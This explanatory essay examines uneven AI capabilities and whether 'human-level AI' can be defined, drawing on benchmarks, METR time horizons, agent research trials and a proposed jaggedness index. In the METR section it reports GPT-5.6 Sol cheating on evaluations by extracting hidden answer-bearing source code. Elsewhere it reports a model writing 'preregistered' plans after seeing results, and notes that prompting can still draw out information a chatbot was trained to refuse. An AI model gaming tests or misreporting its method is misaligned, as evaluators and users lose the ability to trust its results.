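# Jagged AI capabilities and whether "human-level AI" is a definable point

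## What do "jagged" and "human-level" mean when said of AI?

An AI system's abilities are called jagged when they are uneven compared with a person's. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve some problems that almost no one can solve and fail at others that most people find trivial. This makes it unclear what it would mean for AI as a whole to reach "human level", although forecasters and AI developers often talk about it happening.

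In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's top secondary-school students, and each scored 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to The Indian Express, they recommended walking, although he needed to bring the car.

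AI's results in mathematics have since made this contrast sharper. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad problems, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100%.

### Where the word comes from

The observation is older than chatbots. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what people now call Moravec's paradox: machines can outdo humans at some demanding tasks while struggling with others that look basic, because high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) begins its short history of the idea with this paradox. Its next example is GPT-3,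 OpenAI's 2020 language model, which did well on complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Moravec's paradox would not have led anyone to expect the trouble with arithmetic, which has very little to do with perception and which ordinary computers had done faultlessly for decades.

The word "jagged" entered use with an experiment on management consultants, first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an uneven boundary in knowledge work. AI assistance improves people's work on tasks inside the boundary but worsens it on tasks outside, even though the tasks look equally hard to the people doing them.

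They tested this on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (as it stood at the end of April 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. One group of 385 had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 subtasks that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked roughly 25% faster, and received ratings about 32% higher from human graders. The half who had done worse on the baseline task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the other half.

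The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed those details. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received the prompting overview. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

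The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and they pretested both assignments until each fell on the intended side of the boundary. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A narrower finding has aged better. Two assignments from the same job, which the researchers meant to be comparably complex, can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and experienced professionals with bonuses at stake often fail to notice which side an assignment is on.

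This frontier concerns people who work with AI, but in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied "jagged" to the model itself. His social media post *Jagged Intelligence* gave examples of models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. They could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy presented the phrase as his own. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) set out the exchange in *Phrase*, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and thinks the study probably inspired Karpathy.

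### Jagged compared with whom?

Karpathy writes in his post that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards". The abilities are uneven only in comparison with people's, since nobody can say in the abstract whether proving a theorem is more or less of an achievement than noticing that a car has to be at the car wash.

But people are uneven too. A fine pianist may be hopeless at parking. Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing a model with groups of people, and they call it jagged only insofar as its peaks and valleys differ from the human ones. Almost everyone recognises faces with ease and multiplies six-digit numbers slowly and badly, so a machine with exactly that imbalance would count as smooth. So would a machine that trailed people by the same margin at everything. (They also propose an index that puts the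 size of the departure into one number.)

Karpathy contrasts models with humans, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell draws the same contrast in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, writing that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI. An Olympiad medal is therefore good evidence that a teenager can also plan a trip to the garage, but almost no evidence that a model can. Mitchell adds that tests for humans rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet.

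The choice of human baseline can also change the verdict. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, asked 53 of them a variant of Weeraman's question: the user wants to wash his car and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should he walk or drive? On a single try, 42 models chose walking. Wunderlich then had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two choices, and only 71.5% chose driving, the correct answer. They only had to tap a button and may not have thought much about it, so the figure may understate how well they could do if they cared. Even so, it undermines the assumption that any human gets this right. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the people surveyed, answering correctly in seven of ten repeated tries. Five models did better, answering correctly every time.

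If Wunderlich had compared the models with careful adults, nearly all of the models would have looked deficient. Morris and colleagues discuss two main comparison groups, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. They consider experts more useful for safety questions, such as what a model's coding skill implies for computer security. Their basic method compares models and people without tools. In practice both would have calculators and search engines, and the gaps between them could be quite different.

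### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

*Human-level AI* is AI that matches people across the range of human abilities, though part of the dispute is over which people and which abilities count. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, though authors define its threshold differently. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at practically every intellectual task.

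Morris and colleagues point out that the idea of AGI assumes a sufficiently advanced system will be good at most things, much as people are. Jaggedness casts doubt on that assumption. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for puzzle tests that people find easy and machines find hard, rejects it for current systems. "AI does not have general intelligence," he told the newspaper that reported Weeraman's question. "What it has is a lot of different skills."

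Suppose we number the abilities that matter and let $t_i$ be the date on which AI first matches the chosen human baseline on ability $i$. If AI were smooth throughout its development, all the $t_i$ would coincide, and "human level" would be a single date. If it is jagged, they spread out between an earliest date, $\min_i t_i$, and a latest, $\max_i t_i$. The earliest date is a poor candidate for "human level", because pocket calculators matched people at arithmetic half a century ago and no one considered them human-level AI. The latest date is a more natural candidate, but by then AI may have been far beyond people at most of the other abilities for years, and "human-level" would be a strange description of it.

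### Ability, tendency and access

Claims about what AI "can do" often conflate ability, tendency, and access. *Ability* is what a system can do under conditions that bring out its best performance. *Tendency* is what it does in ordinary use. *Access* is what its operators have connected it to, such as tools, files, networks, and money.

The car-wash question shows how far a model's tendencies can differ from its abilities. It began as a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author got the answer "walk" from four chatbots, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a more controlled test, with seven models and several phrasings of three such errands. Six of the models favoured walking in every phrasing of the car-wash question, and those six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly across all three errands. When the experimenters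 masked or neutralised the distance, every model moved toward driving. The short distance had been pushing the models toward the wrong answer, so their errors do not show that they lacked the information that a car has to be present to be washed.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 prompts right. In Wunderlich's test, the same model was right in one try out of ten. He asked about 50 metres instead of 100, worded the question differently and required the model to give its reasoning. Both figures describe the model's tendencies under slightly different conditions, rather than a single ability to handle errands with a car.

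*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a larger scale, using 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each impossibility is obscured by numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models stayed below 30%. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the items that had tripped up a strong model. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models could often supply the missing common sense, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of elicitation, not competence.

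That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The follow-up questions concerned cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it is not very surprising that it had the knowledge. Models carried out the task without objecting in 29% to 60% of the items, depending on the model, and it is less clear whether they had the knowledge in those cases.

A success shows that a system has an ability, at least some of the time, but a failure shows only that it didn't display the ability under those conditions, and a better prompt may get a different result. This matters for risk because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it. Developers train chatbots to turn down such requests, which changes their tendency to answer but doesn't remove the ability. Mitchell notes that clever prompting can still draw out the forbidden information.

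A model's access is also separate from its skill. A model that is expert at finding security flaws can do little from an isolated machine, but much more with a network connection and a working account. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish the model from the system around it, including its tools and interface, and suggest measuring jaggedness for both.

### The window

Some hopes for AI safety depend on a possible period, the *window*, when AI can help greatly, notably with safety research, but cannot yet cause irreversible harm. Before the window, AI is too weak to help much with hard research. After it, AI may be too dangerous to rely on. During the window, AI systems could do a large share of the work of making their successors safe.

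A single human-level point would be convenient for anyone who plans around the window. If all abilities rose together, one measurement would show roughly how useful AI was for research and how dangerous it was at, for example, breaking into computer systems. A laboratory could decide in advance what to do as AI approached the level of a competent professional, and a government could tie its rules to the same milestone. Both would have some warning before the dangerous stage.

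When AI abilities are jagged, the start and end of the window for safety work depend on different things. The window opens at $T_{\text{help}}$, when AI becomes good enough at the tasks safety research requires, which may include judgement and long stretches of independent work. It closes at $T_{\text{harm}}$, when some system first has both an ability sufficient to cause irreversible harm and the access needed to use it. One such ability may be enough, even if the system is weak elsewhere. The window's length is $T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{help}}$, which is not necessarily positive. If it is small, there is little time for safety work, and if it is negative, the window never opens. A chatbot's mistake on a simple question, such as advising someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed, is poor evidence about either date, though it may be reassuring about the general level of AI.

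Is there a point at which AI as a whole becomes human-level, under any reasonable choice of people and abilities? And could AI develop a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, before that point?

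## Where do the AI systems of 2026 stand above and below people?

Both answers depend on how far apart the strengths and weaknesses of current systems are. In November 2026, the leading general models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the research organisation Epoch AI's index of overall ability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Both came out that month, so many of the careful measurements are of models a few weeks or months older.

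### Mathematics, knowledge and code

AI has made some of its most striking recent gains in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original problems written by mathematicians. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

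FrontierMath allows only a loose comparison between AI systems and people. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe its problems as taking experts hours or days, but that is a working time, not a score. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra probably does better on the whole set than any one mathematician would, though not necessarily better than the right specialist on each problem. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores are only rough. Every problem also has a known answer that a computer can check, so the benchmark does not test whether a system can decide what is worth proving, as mathematicians must.

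The human comparison is better for scientific knowledge. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer even with a search engine. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 became the first AI system to outscore human experts in the relevant fields, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models scored 85% by October 2025. The test is of little use now because its questions have been public since 2023, so later models may have seen them in training, and because choosing among four answers is a small part of what a scientist does.

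Humanity's Last Exam is harder, with questions by experts from over 100 fields. Leading models answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that October. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both with tools. Journal du Net warns that OpenAI and Anthropic seldom run their tests under identical conditions, which makes the gap between the two models hard to interpret. There is no natural human score for comparison because no one is an expert in a hundred fields. A model that scores 65% almost certainly answers more questions correctly than any one person could, but the person who wrote each question ought to get it right.

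The best evidence for programming is a real project, the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes that estimate and adds that such projects tend to overrun, so one planned for nine months can take more than two years.

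Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the tool uses the new version.

The comparison with people is one engineer's estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Translating a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do at every point. Still, the project was very large, and the result works well enough for a commercial product.

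Even these strengths don't improve together. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 overall and has a record score for mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on 206 tasks from 11 commercially valuable fields. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

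### Open-ended research

AI does much worse at research when there is no fixed score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents are models that use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model that works with tables.

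Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors for experiments and access to the open web. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public. The original researchers then graded the agents' two papers as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1. David Africa, one of the graders, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

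The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

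The agents struggled with the decisions they made between experiments. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agents could consult an AI reviewer as often as they liked. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their usage budget unused and with papers over the page limit.

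This human baseline is demanding, because the original authors are specialists who had spent months on their questions. Very few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, and the agents would look extremely strong compared with average adults. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the agents left much of their budget unused and the graders objected mainly to poor choices of data and method.

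Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Neither model is among the newest. The team could not properly test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

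### Office work, learning and physical tasks

Scores on office work depend heavily on whether a half-finished job counts. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on tasks at a desktop computer. Most tasks require carrying information between two or more applications, and the tasks average more than 250 steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that it has 108 tasks and that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark's binary accuracy counts a task only if the agent gets full marks, while its partial accuracy gives credit for the parts that are right. Journal du Net lists about 73% for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra without naming the scoring rule. The benchmark uses imitation websites and has a language model play the user, so it is tidier than a real office.

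The choice of scoring rule can make a very large difference. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses projects that would take weeks and require searching thousands of emails, chat threads, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The Decoder gives no human score, and many employees would also miss some items on a long list of criteria.

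Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by giving models tasks from its staff's own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applying the standards it expects of human work. An earlier attempt by one researcher had failed on every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra now score 65% on average. Hong then tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee. The main limitation is that all the tasks come from one research organisation, which also set the standard.

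People also get better at a job by doing it. A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it can carry lessons from one session to the next only as notes or other stored text. There is little evidence on how well this works. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which Epoch AI researchers let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write down lessons from a complex board game. The models had not improved after 30 tries. Most people would probably improve over 30 games, but Kirgis and colleagues mention no human players. The test also supports only a weak conclusion because it used a single game and the models have since had successors.

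None of this covers physical work, where Moravec's paradox suggests the deficit would be largest. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 controls a simulated two-armed robot better than other leading models and most AI systems built for the purpose. This compares the model only with other AI systems, so it doesn't show how close the model is to human performance.

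### Is AI weak at long tasks?

A common explanation for these failures is that AI is weak at long-horizon planning, which is needed for work that takes many steps over hours or days. The best-known measure of this is the *time horizon* from METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.) It then runs the model six times on each task,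 and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success to the length of the task, $t$. In one standard form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

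A two-hour horizon means that a model has about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR compares this person to a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the model's 80% horizon is only about three hours. It has an even chance at a job that takes a person two working days, but it is 80% reliable only at jobs that take less than half a day.

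If we put 16 hours and three hours into the formula, $\beta$ is about 0.57. The same curve implies a horizon of roughly 70 minutes at 90% reliability and four minutes at 99%. Both figures are extrapolations and could be badly wrong. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Random slips explain only part of the gap. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate partly reflects jaggedness, since the model can do some tasks but not others of similar length. How much failures matter depends on the purpose. An accountant needs nearly every return to be right, but someone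 trying to break into a computer system may need only one success in many attempts.

METR's figures for the newest models are also very uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that even Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating. METR (2026) found that the model extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer, among other tricks, and that its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such runs. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

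A time horizon measured in software is also a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but at different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

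In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart therefore greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's internal data partly supports his argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below 16 hours. However, the models and tasks differ from METR's, and OpenAI had to estimate both the success rates and the human times.

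But OpenAI's figures also suggest that the kind of work affects success more than the length of the task. The success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Some kinds of work may involve longer tasks than others, but a 54-point difference would be hard to explain by length alone.

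AI can now handle long tasks, at least when the work is well specified and a computer can check it. One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* reports that in June 2026 Fable 5 worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied kept complicated experiments running for days and could draw up sensible plans, but they were weak at following a plan and recognising when to abandon it. They ignored their own schedules and lost track of instructions as the project went on.

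### What remains of the weakness

Reliability is still a problem on much shorter tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, according to OpenAI's own figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard, a model that was right 91% of the time would produce about this result, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. It would get more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five tries, even though a score of 91% looks close to mastery.

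Judgement is harder to measure. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, but it fits the pattern of errors on AA-Briefcase, where weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources, and these mistakes are harder to catch because the work looks finished.

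Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and one of the researchers on the consultants study, gives a detailed example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and tried it on several ambitious projects. These are one expert's observations on tasks he chose himself, with no human comparison group, although he has long experience of judging student work.

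Fable 5.2 did best when it could check whether something worked. Mollick asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

Mollick then told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. He stopped the experiment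 before launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor value. The trial shows that the model can plan a business but not whether it can run one, which Mollick doubts it could do consistently.

In another project, the model recreated a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. When Mollick asked the model to explain the poems' rhythm and word choice, it wrote confident readings that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each of these problems within minutes, but only after he complained. Mollick is unsure how much of this was the model's weakness and how much was a difference in taste or his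 own failure to say what he wanted.

The research project most resembles the work that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Mollick asked for an original study in entrepreneurship, and the model chose to examine the effects of changing the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

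The paper was not publishable, however. Mollick told the model to preregister its hypothesis and methods, which means recording them publicly before doing the analysis. But the model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. The paper also ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The older agents in the Kirgis study responded to criticism similarly, by adding caveats to a weak design. Fable 5.2 started from a better design, so the comparison suggests that AI agents have improved more at research than at revision.

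Mollick spent less than an hour on the study, which he thinks would have taken a person months. He had another model, GPT-6 Pro, peer review the work, and it twice found problems that needed fixing. No human has fully checked the results, so there may be errors that neither model noticed.

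## Can an uneven profile be reduced to a single level?

Whether a system with such uneven results is at, above or below human level depends on which people it is compared with, which tasks are included, the conditions under which the system and the people are tested, and how the scores are combined. People who use the phrase "human-level" seldom specify these choices, and changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion.

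### Which people, which tasks, and at what price?

People differ greatly in how well they do any given mental task. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* treats this as the first core problem with "human level intelligence". People's results on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzle test, are a good example. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online. On the harder half of the set, people solved 47.8% of the puzzles on average with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. About a quarter of them dropped out before the end, so the last figure could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. But for 98.8% of the same puzzles, at least one of the roughly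 ten people who tried found the answer.

So a model that scores 75% beats the average participant but falls far short of the participants taken together. It isn't always clear which of these a published human score measures. The next version, ARC-AGI-2, has a listed human score of 100%. According to *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the test, also gives the criterion as two successful people per puzzle and says it tested more than 400 people. A table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, in one of the third version's interactive environments, ten people each cleared between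 zero and seven levels.

The choice of tasks is just as unsettled. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to list them. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, has a manageable 10 to 20 entries, but it may leave out skills that people lack, and nobody has shown that a high score on such a list carries over to practical work. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret but much longer. One American catalogue of occupations has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is a list of the tasks people use AI for, which changes with the economy and always lags behind it.

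Whether AI is human-level also depends on what counts as doing the task. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse, much cheaper haircuts. If those machines are not human-level, AI could replace everyone without ever being human-level, but if they are, someone has to decide how much worse a haircut can be. Test conditions also affect the comparison. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares three models with people on puzzles related to ARC, and varies whether the puzzles come as text or images, how much reasoning effort the models use, and whether they have programming tools.

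The date of human-level AI can shift by years depending on whether the definition includes price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes a machine that does what a person does at any cost from one that does it for a person's wage, and thinks the first could come years before the second. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that cost a hundred times as much as the worker it matched would cost the same as the worker in a little over three years.

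### The jaggedness index

Suppose someone has settled all this. The tests still use different scales, and Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to make them comparable. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human mean $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the mean:

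$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A $z$ of 0 is the average of the chosen human group, and +1 is one standard deviation above it. They then clip the scores, so that anything beyond +3 or −3 counts as +3 or −3. This stops one enormous lead from swamping everything else. The clipped scores side by side are the model's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index $J$ is their standard deviation:

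$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z$ is the mean of the clipped scores. A model that trails or leads people by the same margin at everything has a $J$ of 0.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025 (a 15-question mathematics exam) and ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | $z$ |
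|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mean of 0.49 and a $J$ of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and a $J$ of 0.91, so by these measures it is both more capable and smoother. With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two $z$-scores, so the gap between mathematics and visual puzzles shrank from about 3.0 human standard deviations to 1.8.

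Morris and colleagues use this example only to illustrate the arithmetic. They don't present it as a finding about the models or endorse the two tests. They are right to be cautious, because almost every choice in the example affects the answer.

The two human baselines come from different groups. The AIME is for secondary-school students who did well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The ARC figure comes from participants LeGris and colleagues recruited online. Most ordinary adults would probably answer very few AIME questions correctly, if any. If they were the baseline for mathematics, both models would reach the ceiling of +3, and $J$ would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the ARC baseline could have an even larger effect. The ARC leaderboard lists a human score of 98%, which would put Gemini 3 Pro's 75% below human level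 rather than above it.

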